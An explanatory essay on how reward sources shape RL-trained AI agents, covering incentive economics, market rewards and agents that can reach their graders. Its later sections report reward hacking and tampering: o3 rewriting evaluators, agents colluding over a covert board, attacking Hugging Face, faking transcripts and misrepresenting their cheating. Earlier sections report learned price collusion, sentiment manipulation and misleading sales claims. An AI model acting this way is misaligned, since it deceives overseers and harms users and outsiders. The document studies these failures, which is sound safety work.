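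Several commenters disagreed with Byrnes's post or qualified it. One thought that human feedback would deal with the examples of coercion. Early in training, an agent is too weak to force anyone to praise it, and any attempt would earn a bad rating. If it became coercive later, the cause would be how it had generalized from its training, not a reward for coercion. Byrnes answered that a strong learner can revise what it learned early on. A chess program soon learns that losing its queen is bad, but it can still discover queen sacrifices. Both expect trouble but disagree about its cause, which affects whether a better reward could prevent it.

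Another commenter argued that gaming would also hold back capabilities. An agent that fakes its results isn't much use, so companies may have to solve the problem before they can build anything very powerful. Byrnes replied that they could use a reward button, which the user presses only after checking that the work succeeded. This is often easy, since people can tell whether an app works without knowing how to write one. The approach would produce useful agents that have no concern for their users, and it would work until an agent could seize the button. It would also fail for work that people can't reliably check, which Byrnes says includes AI safety research.

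One commenter suggested that Silver could reply that the scheme is incomplete, but researchers will have time to improve it before agents can do irreversible damage. Much of the dispute depends on whether they will have that time. Silver has said on a podcast that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remains. Byrnes worries that developers would train away any early warning signs and congratulate themselves. No evidence settles how much warning there would be or whether developers would respond well.

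### What economists found about measurable work

Economists studied a similar problem in employees decades earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom use a model to show when this neglect would occur.

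Suppose a student hires a Spanish tutor and pays a bonus based on an exam that measures grammar perfectly but doesn't cover conversation. An extra hour on grammar is worth €20 to the student and an extra hour on conversation is worth €40. The bonus makes the tutor spend more time on grammar, but each added hour takes half an hour from conversation. The student gains €20 and loses 0.5 × €40, which is also €20. The best bonus is therefore zero. More generally, if we ignore the cost of making the tutor's income uncertain, the best bonus per hour of measured work is

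$$\alpha = B_1 - s B_2$$

where B₁ is the value of another hour of measured work, B₂ is the value of another hour of unmeasured work, and s is the number of unmeasured hours lost for each measured hour gained. If conversation were worth €50 an hour, the formula would give −€5, so the student should discourage grammar slightly. If teaching grammar made conversation easier to teach, s would be negative and the best bonus would be higher than €20.

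The paper also covers a more extreme case, in which the unmeasured work is essential and the tutor doesn't mind how the hours are divided. Suppose the tutor will work 10 hours for a fixed wage, and the lessons are worth €20 × √(grammar hours × conversation hours). An even split is worth €100. If there is any bonus for grammar, the tutor earns the most by spending all 10 hours on it, which doubles the measured work but reduces the value of the lessons to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage beats any bonus in cases like this.

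In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) considers a measure that adds useful work and manipulation together. A step tracker attached to a paint shaker fits this model, because it records real steps plus fake ones. Suppose real and fake steps each cost the worker half the square of the effort. At a pay rate of α, the worker puts effort α into each, which produces α of real value at a total cost of α². The net gain is α − α², which is 0.25 when α is 0.5 but zero when α is 1, because the cost of faking then cancels the net gain from the real steps.

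Holmström gives two real examples of people gaming a measurement. After schools in Atlanta came under pressure to raise test scores, investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test, and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected students' answers. Managers at Wells Fargo, who had daily sales targets, opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties.

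The comparison with AI training has limits. A language model doesn't get tired or want a wage, though its steps per episode and the user's time are limited. A fixed wage has no direct equivalent, since a model that gets the same reward for everything learns nothing from it. The economic model works for employees because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work willingly and follow instructions about how to divide it. The closest counterpart in a language model is probably the behavior it learned from human writing. A stronger KL penalty or a shorter training run would preserve more of that behavior, much as a smaller bonus leaves more of the tutor's time for conversation. An agent trained with no human data would have no such behavior to preserve.

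Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. Developers could likewise reserve grounded rewards for tasks where the measurement covers nearly everything that matters. The strength of a new material is a better candidate for such a reward than someone's health.

### When a measurement is safer than a judgement

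A model can't improve a measurement such as heart rate just by sounding confident, so rewards based on measurements rule out much of the gaming that works on human raters and AI judges. The claim that these rewards are safer overall rests on three assumptions.

One assumption is that the agent can't reach the sensor. The paint shaker breaks this assumption and counts as reward tampering, because it corrupts the grader's input. Forced exercise isn't tampering, because the tracker is working properly. Some sensors are easier to protect than others, and an exercise app is much closer to a user's tracker than a climate agent is to an observatory. Byrnes mentions storing rewards as cryptographic tokens in a guarded underground bunker with no network connection, but he expects this would only delay a capable agent. The two-level scheme also measures the user's satisfaction, and nobody can put the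 user out of an assistant's reach, because the assistant's job is to talk to them.

Grounded rewards also have to account for side effects. Holmström suggests that pressure for measurable results in oil exploration probably contributed to BP's spill in the Gulf of Mexico, because small delays in repairs and safety checks were hard to monitor. User feedback can catch harms the user notices and minds, but it may miss harm to other people or harm the agent hides. Developers can add a measurement for each problem they find, but Byrnes expects an agent that loses one harmful strategy to move to the nearest one the reward still allows.

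Finally, the consequences have to arrive soon enough to correct the agent. If a tutor's only reward is an exam score in June, nine months of bad teaching can pass before the score shows it. Silver and Sutton see some safety in slow results, since drug trials and other physical experiments may limit how fast AI can improve itself. Developers may be tempted to reward predicted results instead of waiting, but a network that predicts results is another reward model, with the usual weaknesses. They could also set shorter goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. Byrnes agrees that this might remove much of the agent's reason to seek power over people, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want these agents to learn.

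## Markets as a source of reward: trades, forecasts and sales

A market-based reward is a score set by prices, profits, sales or settled bets. A market can shorten the wait for a result. A share price moves within seconds of news that will affect a company's profits for years, because traders are betting on those profits. Silver and Sutton list profit as a grounded reward, so their general argument applies to it.

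JonLuca's blog post *Markets as the ultimate RL environment* argues that financial markets have further advantages. A price pools the partial views of many people about demand, regulation, management and interest rates, and those people have money at risk. Language models learn mostly from text, which is full of explanations written after the event. They can argue well for false conclusions, but a trader who acts on such an argument loses money.

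Rivals also remove easy exploits. Traders who exploit a mispriced share push its price toward the correct level, so the opportunity disappears, whereas a trick in a simulator keeps working until someone changes the rules. Finally, a trading agent's account balance provides a ready-made reward, while someone training a robot hand has to decide how much reward each bit of progress deserves.

JonLuca concedes that markets are noisy, manipulated and often wrong, and that most professionals consider reinforcement learning too brittle for trading. The argument about rivals applies only to training in a live market. Researchers usually find it easier to train on recorded prices, but these don't react to the model's trades, so the model can repeat the same exploit and it will work every time.

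### Turning money into a score

JonLuca lists three possible rewards: net present value, profit, and the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above a safe interest rate by how much returns vary. These can rank strategies differently. A strategy that earns 12% above the safe rate with a standard deviation of 24% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, while one that earns 6% above it with a standard deviation of 6% has a ratio of 1. The first ranks higher on profit and the second on the Sharpe ratio, so someone has to choose which measure to reward.

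The choices multiply in practice. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read news, accounts and price data about a company, write an investment case and finish with one of five ratings, from "strong sell" to "strong buy". Their first version, Trading-R0, had a reward based on e, the stock's return minus the market's return over a fixed period:

$$R = \begin{cases} b\left(1 - \dfrac{|e|}{\delta}\right) & \text{hold, } |e| \le \delta \\[2ex] -\gamma b\,\dfrac{|e| - \delta}{u - \delta} & \text{hold, } |e| > \delta \\[2ex] b\left(1 - \dfrac{\big|\,|s| - I(e)\,\big|}{2}\right) m(e) - \kappa & \text{right direction} \\[2ex] -\gamma b\, m(e) - \kappa & \text{wrong direction} \end{cases}$$

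Here b is the largest possible reward, and s is the rating on a scale from −2 to 2. I(e) is the strength of rating that the price move deserved (0, 1 or 2), and m(e) is the size of the move as a share of u, up to a maximum of 1. The result can't fall below −γb. (The paper prints the same expression for right and wrong calls, so the last line follows its description in words.)

The neutral band δ rewards the model for holding when the stock barely moves. The cap u stops a few extreme moves from dominating what the model learns. Each trade costs κ, and γ increases the penalty for mistakes.

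Suppose b is 1, δ is 1%, u is 5%, κ is 0.02 and γ is 1.5, and the right rating is "buy" for moves above 1% and "strong buy" for moves above 4%. If the stock beats the market by 3%, the reward is 0.58 for "buy", 0.28 for "strong buy", −0.75 for "hold" and −0.92 for "sell". "Strong buy" earns 0.98 whether the stock beats the market by 5% or by 10%, although the investor would make twice as much at 10%.

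Xiao and colleagues also penalized what they call the "HOLD hack", in which the model says "hold" when the price moved enough to justify a trade. They rewarded the answer's format too, such as the number and length of its sections, and combined everything into one score. Training was unstable, and the model gamed the format rewards. Some answers had clean headings and balanced sections but were padded or lacked real analysis.

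The final model, Trading-R1, learned format, evidence and decisions in separate stages. The researchers replaced the formula with a table of 25 rewards set by hand. It gives 1 for the exact rating and 0.75 for the right direction at the wrong strength. They wanted to penalize false optimism most, but the largest penalty in the printed table, −2.25, is for a "strong sell" when "strong buy" was correct. They also chose how common each correct rating would be, labeling 47% of cases "buy" or "strong buy" and only 15% "sell" or "strong sell", because the large companies they had chosen tend to rise.

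Rewarding raw profit would avoid most of these decisions, but a few lucky trades could then dominate training, so developers still have to convert profit into a usable score.

### Forecasts and honest probabilities

A forecasting model doesn't need to trade. Developers can ask it for a probability, wait for the event and score the answer. The Brier score, a standard choice, charges

$$(p - y)^2$$

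where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the average loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The forecast affects only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. Stating the true probability is therefore the best strategy, and a scoring rule with this property is called proper. For an event with a 60% chance, an honest forecast has an average loss of 0.24, while a forecast of 90% has a loss of 0.33.

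Other plausible penalties can favor exaggerated forecasts over honest ones. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, an honest forecast of 60% would receive an average penalty of 0.48, while a forecast of 100% would receive only 0.40.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 10,000 past questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. For each question, the model received news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability. A larger run added about 100,000 computer-generated questions.

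The researchers tested the models on 1,265 later questions. A forecaster that always said 50% would have a loss of 0.25. The starting model's loss was 0.215, and that of OpenAI's o1 was 0.202. The best trained model, with seven answers combined, reached 0.190, but Polymarket's prices were more accurate, at 0.151.

In a trading simulation, the trained model bet one share on each question, at the market price plus a cent for costs. It made $52 on $433 staked, compared with $39 for o1. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still profit if it adds information on some questions. Almost all the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When prices indicated high confidence, betting against them worked no better than chance.

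### How training can spoil a proper score

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty on average, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can reverse that incentive.

Suppose an event has a 95% chance of happening, and half of the model's attempts forecast 95% while the other half forecast 100%. The 95% forecast has the lower average loss, 0.0475 against 0.05. If the event happens, the attempts that forecast 100% score slightly better, and GRPO gives them an advantage of +1. If it doesn't happen, they score worse and get −1. The event happens 95% of the time, so their average advantage is 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.90, and training pushes the model toward forecasting 100%.

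Without the division, attempts that forecast 100% would have an advantage of 0.00125 when the event happened and −0.04875 when it didn't. The average would be −0.00125, so training would favor the honest forecast.

Turtel and colleagues saw this kind of overconfidence. After standard GRPO training, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one case it gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference. When the researchers removed the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but the model began mixing Chinese into its English and writing gibberish. Although the reward has a simple mathematical justification, they had to add hand-made penalties for foreign text, nonsense and missing explanations.

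### When the forecaster can change the event

Proper scoring also assumes that the forecaster can't affect the event. An honest forecast of an event with a 60% chance has an expected loss of 0.24. If the forecaster can push the chance up to 95% and then forecasts 95%, its expected loss falls to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Pushing the chance down to 5% and forecasting 5% gives the same loss. The forecast is accurate in both cases, so checking accuracy would not reveal the manipulation. The reward is higher when events are more predictable, whether or not the outcome is good for anyone.

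A forecaster can earn more reward by being dishonest if the forecast influences the event. For example, publishing a probability p of a bank run might make the actual probability 0.2 + 0.7p, because worried customers withdraw their money. A forecast of about 67% would be accurate and have an expected loss of 0.22. An exaggerated forecast of 100% would make the run 90% likely and have an expected loss of only 0.10.

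The model that Turtel and colleagues trained had no such power, because its reward came from events that were already settled. This is an advantage of historical questions. A model that forecasts live events, has a large audience and keeps learning from the results would lack this protection.

### Talking up a price

A trader can profit by predicting a price or by moving it. Someone who owns 1,000 shares and talks the price up by 50 cents gains $500 without forecasting anything. In a "pump and dump", which is securities fraud in the United States, a trader makes exaggerated claims about shares they own and then sells them at the higher price.

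*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) tested whether a trading agent would learn something similar. The agent chose how many shares to buy or sell and, separately, how positive or negative to sound about the stock. A small Llama model from Meta then wrote a social media post with that sentiment. A third, rule-based program read the feed about once a minute and traded in line with its mood. The market and the feed were simulated, partly to avoid committing securities fraud.

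The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its holdings. It learned to increase this reward by manipulating the sentiment of its posts. Because the price of those holdings determined the reward, influencing it through posts is a form of reward tampering.

The Llama model received no training in the experiment. It was prompted to write as an opinionated stock analyst with a given feeling about the stock. In one sample post, it described a series of sell orders as a sign of investor confidence. A test of the language model for reward-seeking would presumably find nothing, because only the trading agent that gave it instructions learned during the experiment.

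Byrd gave the agent direct control over sentiment and built a trader that was easy to influence, so the experiment can't show how well the method would work on real investors. It does show that an agent rewarded only for profit may manipulate sentiment when it can, without anyone suggesting fraud. Byrd also reports earlier work in which a trading agent inadvertently discovered spoofing. A spoofer creates a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders it intends to cancel.

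### Rivals that keep prices high

Competition normally protects customers because a seller who charges too much loses business to a rival. Sellers can avoid this by forming a cartel, in which they all keep prices high and share the profits. Each member could earn more by secretly undercutting the others, so a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who cheats.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, October 2026) looked for this kind of punishment among language models trained on profit. High prices alone wouldn't prove it, since sellers may just misjudge the market. Tran and Yu therefore copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and checked whether the rival responded and whether the cut was profitable.

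One study trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with GRPO to set prices against three kinds of rival, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The profits below come from one run for each kind of rival and are scaled so that competitive profits equal 1.

| Rival during training | What the model learned | Profit against its own copy | Did the copies punish a 10% cut? |
|---|---|---|---|
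| A copy of the model | A fixed markup | Slightly above 1 | No |
| One that copied the model's last price | To keep its price high | 1.50 | No, in all three runs |
| One that often undercut the model | To match price cuts | 1.49 | Yes, in four of nine runs |

The models in the last two rows charged nearly the same prices and earned nearly the same profits. In the second row, either seller could have gained by cutting its price by 10%, but neither had learned to do so. In the third, cutting the price lost money because each copy matched its rival's cut in full. Nobody had told the models to collude, and they couldn't message each other. The copies had learned to match cuts because doing so was profitable against a cheating rival, and this also kept prices high when they competed with each other.

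This enforcement was weak, since price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable and two of the four successful runs only narrowly passed the test. In two of the nine runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war.

The models never learned the best response to the cheating rival, which was to start a costly price war that would stop the rival from cheating for ten periods. In each run, the model tried this only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 chances. When the researchers forced a price war in one of every ten responses to cheating, the model learned the strategy in all four runs. A model that explores more widely might therefore learn stronger forms of collusion.

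The study covers small models in simplified two-seller markets, and Tran and Yu warn that larger models or longer training may give different results. GPT-5.2, one of the models they tested but did not train, matched a 10% price cut in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

The result still weakens the claim that rivals remove exploits. Rivals have a reason to remove an exploit that costs them money, but not one whose cost falls on customers. Many sellers may also soon be using copies of the same model.

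### Sales without a measure of honesty

Sales give an agent a simpler reward than share prices, because a deal either closes or doesn't. In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to bargain with three buyers over three similar products. Each buyer could buy one product and had a secret maximum price for each of the three. The model could send only seven messages in total, so it had to decide which buyers to pursue.

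The reward was the share of the possible profit that the seller captured:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{\text{sold}} \min(P_{\text{deal}} - C,\; P_{\text{list}} - C)}{\sum_{\text{all}} (P_{\text{list}} - C)}$$

P_deal is the agreed price, P_list is the advertised price and C is the seller's cost. An agent that broke a rule, such as by offering to sell below cost, got a reward of −1 instead. The advertised price acted as a cap, so the agent couldn't increase its reward by charging a confused buyer more than that.

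In one example, a shop had three video recorders, and selling all of them at the advertised price would have made a profit of $277.91. A buyer first offered $40 for the cheapest, which was less than the shop had paid for it. The seller refused and offered the two more expensive recorders instead. It then accepted $140 for one that had cost the shop $55.99. The profit was $84.01, about 30% of the possible total. The buyer would have paid up to $147.60.

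Training raised the average reward from −0.329 to 0.407, ahead of the much larger Kimi K2.6 at 0.379 and GPT-5.4 at 0.309. Much of the increase came from following the rules, since the share of episodes with a violation fell from 43.3% to 1.3%. The model also got better at selling, capturing 42.5% of the possible profit in episodes without violations, up from 18.4%. It sold fewer of its items than GPT-5.4 (64.7% against 78.1%) but made more from them by turning down poor offers.

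Liu and colleagues evaluated the model on six measures covering reward, deals, rule-following, profit and matching products to buyers, but none tested whether the seller told the truth. The buyers were language models with fixed spending limits, and they couldn't try a product and return it if it didn't match its description. So the study shows that a model can learn to bargain when rewarded for profit, but leaves open whether this one also learned to mislead.

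In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for false claims in text written by two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two messages.

Instead of standard reinforcement learning, the researchers used two methods that still train the model toward whatever messages win over the audience. Rejection fine-tuning discarded the losing messages and trained the model to imitate the ones most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trained it to predict what each audience member had thought.

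The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o checked the messages for claims that the source material didn't support.

| Task | Model | Gain (points) | Messages with false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
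| Elections | Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't penalize these inventions.

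Deception did not consistently rise with win rate. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, while rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's share of misleading sales pitches from 0.91% to 1.43% but barely changed its win rate. The increases in misleading sales pitches were also small in absolute terms. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater by pairing a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from Llama models trained by different methods. In the model with the larger sales gain, 6.26 points, misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.41%, a relative increase of 5.7%.

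El and Zou suggest that real people might do better than the simulated audience because they can use outside knowledge and punish invented claims. Using real people would help most with claims they can check, such as whether a watch case is silicone, and less with claims about a distant bombing or a candidate's private record.

### Buyers and traders as overseers

Developers could also use what human buyers pay for a model's work as the reward. Buyers have some advantages over hired raters as judges of that work. They spend their own money, compare competing offers and learn more by using what they bought. Cursor's training on the edits that users keep is similar, but users don't pay separately for each edit.

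A refund would let buyers judge the work after the sale, but it wouldn't be enough if they often missed mistakes. The programming students in Wen's study approved 47.9% of the trained model's wrong programs. If buyers did the same and got a full refund whenever they noticed a fault, a convincing fake would earn 0.48 of the price on average, while an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success would earn 0.30. To make the honest attempt pay better, the developer would have to add a fine of at least 35% of the price, which would cut the fake's average earnings to about 0.30 (0.48 − 0.52 × 0.35). Setting that fine would require knowing roughly what share of fakes go unnoticed.

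*AI safety via market making* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) proposes a different use of a market, to help a person judge a question that would be too hard for them alone. One model, the market maker, predicts how likely the person will think some answer is after reading all the arguments. A second model, the adversary, then presents an argument and is rewarded according to how far the market maker's prediction moves. After several rounds of this, the person states their belief, and the market maker is scored on how well it predicted that belief.

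Suppose the question is whether a program contains a serious bug, and the market maker starts at 30%. The adversary could use a misleading argument to persuade the person that there is one, and the prediction might jump to 80%. But if a good rebuttal would lower the person's estimate to 10%, the adversary could earn a further 70 points by presenting it next. A well-trained market maker would anticipate the rebuttal and not move to 80%. Ideally, its prediction settles where no further argument would change the person's mind.

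The adversary can argue for either side, whereas a debater usually has to defend one position. The design also avoids part of the problem with forecasters that influence events, because the market maker, which earns the forecasting reward, presents no arguments. The adversary is the one supposed to change the person's mind.

The system still depends on the person's judgment, because it predicts what they would believe after hearing the arguments. That belief can be false if a misleading argument has no rebuttal they can follow. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained against a weak judge bluffed and invented quotations, and an adversary rewarded for moving a prediction could learn to do the same. The proposal works best where the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, which Cotra thought was more likely in mathematics than in economics or policy.

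### What a market reward takes for granted

Using prices, profits or sales as a reward relies on several assumptions:

- The agent trades too little to move the price. A simulated bet of one share meets this condition, but the same strategy with large stakes would get worse prices and affect what other traders believe.
- The agent has no power over the event that settles its score. An agent that can publish posts, place orders or contact the people involved may have some.
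- The reward includes harm to other people. A cartel's customers and the readers of a false news story bear costs that don't appear in the seller's profit. Fines can add those costs, but only when someone detects the harm.
- Luck averages out during training.
- Historical data don't give away the answers.

Luck is a particular problem for GRPO because every attempt at the same question shares one outcome. If a share price jumps after a surprise takeover bid, all the attempts that said "buy" do well, whatever their reasoning. Only many independent outcomes can correct for this. Xiao and colleagues had about 100,000 training examples, but these were roughly 20 versions each of fewer than 5,000 cases, one for each trading day and each stock or fund (354 days and 14 stocks and funds). Even those cases aren't fully independent, because the price changes for neighboring days overlap.

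Trading-R1 was also tested for only three months. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, so for a three-month test it is about 2. Trading-R1's ratios on six stocks and funds ranged from 0.86 to 2.72, so none is clearly above zero on its own.

A model can score well on forecasts by recalling leaked answers instead of predicting. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each training question only once, because repeated exposure would have taught it the outcomes. They dated every test forecast after the last training question had been settled, and used OpenAI's o3 to find news articles that revealed later events. They also excluded test questions whose scheduled closing date was still in the future when they built the dataset. Without this rule, a dataset built in June could include a question such as "Will the minister resign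 by December?" only if it had already been settled, most likely because the minister had resigned.

Trading-R1 had weaker protection against hindsight. Its training data ran from January 2024 to May 2025, and its test covered June to August 2024. Xiao and colleagues say they held out those three months, but the model could still have learned from later news how the companies had done that summer.

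The correct ratings may also have been miscalculated. According to the text, they depend on returns over the following 3, 7 and 15 days, but the printed algorithm compares each day's price with earlier prices. This may only be a misprint, but if the training code did the same, the model could have earned the full reward for its ratings by describing price changes over the previous two weeks, using prices that could be included in its prompt.

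## When an agent can reach its own grader

Trading-R1 may have had the answers in its prompt by accident, but an agent that can run commands can search for them. If the tests, the scoring code or a file of correct answers is on the machine where it works, the agent may be able to raise its score without doing the task, however carefully designed the reward is.

So an agent's access to its grader while it works may matter more than where the score comes from. A thorough test suite that the agent can edit is a worse source of reward than a limited one that it can't.

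### What there is to reach

The tests are the most obvious target. An agent that deletes a failing test, or swaps it for an easier one, gets a full score for broken code. An agent can also rewrite the scoring code to report success, which is called reward tampering, or read it to learn what it doesn't check.

Some graders also store a correct answer for comparison, and copies of that answer may exist elsewhere. Tasks built from bugs that someone has already fixed are especially exposed, because the fix is often public. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that Cursor audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at such tasks. An AI auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out.

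Logs are a target when the grader reads them to see what the agent did, as some AI judges do. An agent that can alter its logs can make a shortcut look like honest work. The last targets are the people and services the agent deals with during the task, such as a user who will rate it, a website it consults or a shared system that supplies software.

Which of these exist depends on the reward source:

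| Reward source | What an agent may be able to reach | How far a developer can close it off |
|---|---|---|
| Program check | Tests, scoring code, stored answers | Mostly, by grading a copy of the work on another machine, though public answers stay within reach of an agent with internet access |
| Human judgement | The rater or user, and the records they see | Paid raters can work apart from the agent, but users can't |
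| AI judge | The judge's instructions, any log it reads, and the judge itself through the text of the output | The instructions can stay private, but the judge has to read the output |
| Measurement of the world | The sensor, its log, and whatever it measures | Depends on the sensor, and the agent usually has to affect the thing measured |
| Market | Prices, through posts and orders, and the events that settle a bet | Fully for events already settled, hardly at all in a live market |

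The reward source therefore still matters, because it determines how much of the grading a developer can keep out of the agent's reach. A developer can copy a bug fix to another machine and test it there, but can't isolate a user from the agent in the same way.

### Early cases from METR

The clearest early record of agents tampering with their graders is *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an independent organization that tests advanced models. On one task, instead of writing a fast program, OpenAI's o3 returned the correct answer the scoring system had already computed, and it also interfered with the timing. On another, it changed the comparison so that any answer counted as correct. On a third, it replaced the evaluator with a version that always reported a perfect score.

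METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad collection of tasks, and in roughly 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have made cheating easier and suggested the idea. But METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and the agents ran with different supporting software, so access to the grader may explain only part of the difference.

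o3 could tell that it was cheating, at least on some tasks. METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions made little difference on one task. In the results that Rogero reprints, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat and 95% when told to use only methods the designer likely intended. With 20 runs per prompt, the differences could easily be due to chance.

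### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified weakness in a piece of software to break in and retrieve a secret string called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next, based on a six-day investigation on OpenAI's premises.

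ExploitGym estimates that the specified weakness offers no way into about 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some of them noticed traces of other agents in a shared software system and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks without breaking into anything. Submitting it would presumably have been enough to pass. But their instructions said that any unintended approach would fail, and after reading the benchmark's paper they mistakenly believed that a scorer would check their transcripts for the method they used.

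The agents therefore looked for ways to fake a legitimate capture and erase the evidence that they had already seen the flag. Some searched for login details for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, because they hoped records of other ExploitGym runs would reveal how the scorer worked. About 700 agents eventually took part in the attack on the platform. Of the 533 that were active on the board as the attack began to spread, over 90% quickly joined in, though their reasoning showed they recognized it as unethical and outside their task.

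Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand the scorer, more than to steal answers. This fits the fact that many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

The agents also tampered with their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent had faked some entries, for example by appearing to run one command while running another. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests of the technique. When agents gave a reason for the changes, it was always to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The agents had cheated despite the threat of a check on their methods, and that threat gave them a reason to tamper with the transcripts.

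The details warrant some caution because the investigators had far too much material to read and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze it. They caught Sol making errors and say they can't rule out that it misled them.

Similar behavior had appeared in training before the ExploitGym test. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages and later had administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July, then revoked the access, patched the weaknesses and continued training. Within days, the agents had found a new way to communicate through the same system.

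On July 19, after the Hugging Face incident, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, according to an OpenAI account that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (November 2026). They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Retrieving the code only showed them how the grader worked, but changing evaluation settings is reward tampering or very close to it. Wijk and colleagues looked only at events up to July 13, so their finding about motive doesn't cover this incident.

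### Cheating in the UK's tests

Other models have also tried to cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers tests in which models also had to find flags by hacking a simulated system within set rules. All five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

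AISI counts as cheating any action that seeks a shortcut by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems that weren't the target or probed the evaluation software for the answer. An AI monitor counted the cases and may have missed some, so the rates are lower bounds. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that how developers train a model matters as well as its ability.

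In the worst case, the task was again impossible, this time because AISI had misconfigured it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems.

When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, so questioning them could not replace watching what they did. They described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. In some cases, a model considered in its reasoning whether a step would be cheating and took it anyway.

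Agents can also target people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes another cyber test that month, with open internet access and some safety filters off, in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer wasn't grading anything, but a model that pressures a stranger in order to finish a task might do the same to a rater.

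### Planting loopholes on purpose

Incidents show what agents have done but not how often they would do it, and someone has to decide whether each one was cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) addresses this by giving models text games such as Wordle, along with a small file system that contains a deliberately planted loophole. A program records a hack whenever a model uses the loophole, so no human or AI judge has to interpret the transcript.

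Twelve models played in runs of three games, and a run counted as a hack if the model used a loophole in any of them:

| Loophole | What the program counted | Average share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Reading a file that contained the answer | 12.7% |
| Logical bug | Exploiting a planted error in the game's code | 34.8% |
| Readable opponent | Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% |
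| Editable opponent | Inserting text into what the opponent sees | 3.8% |

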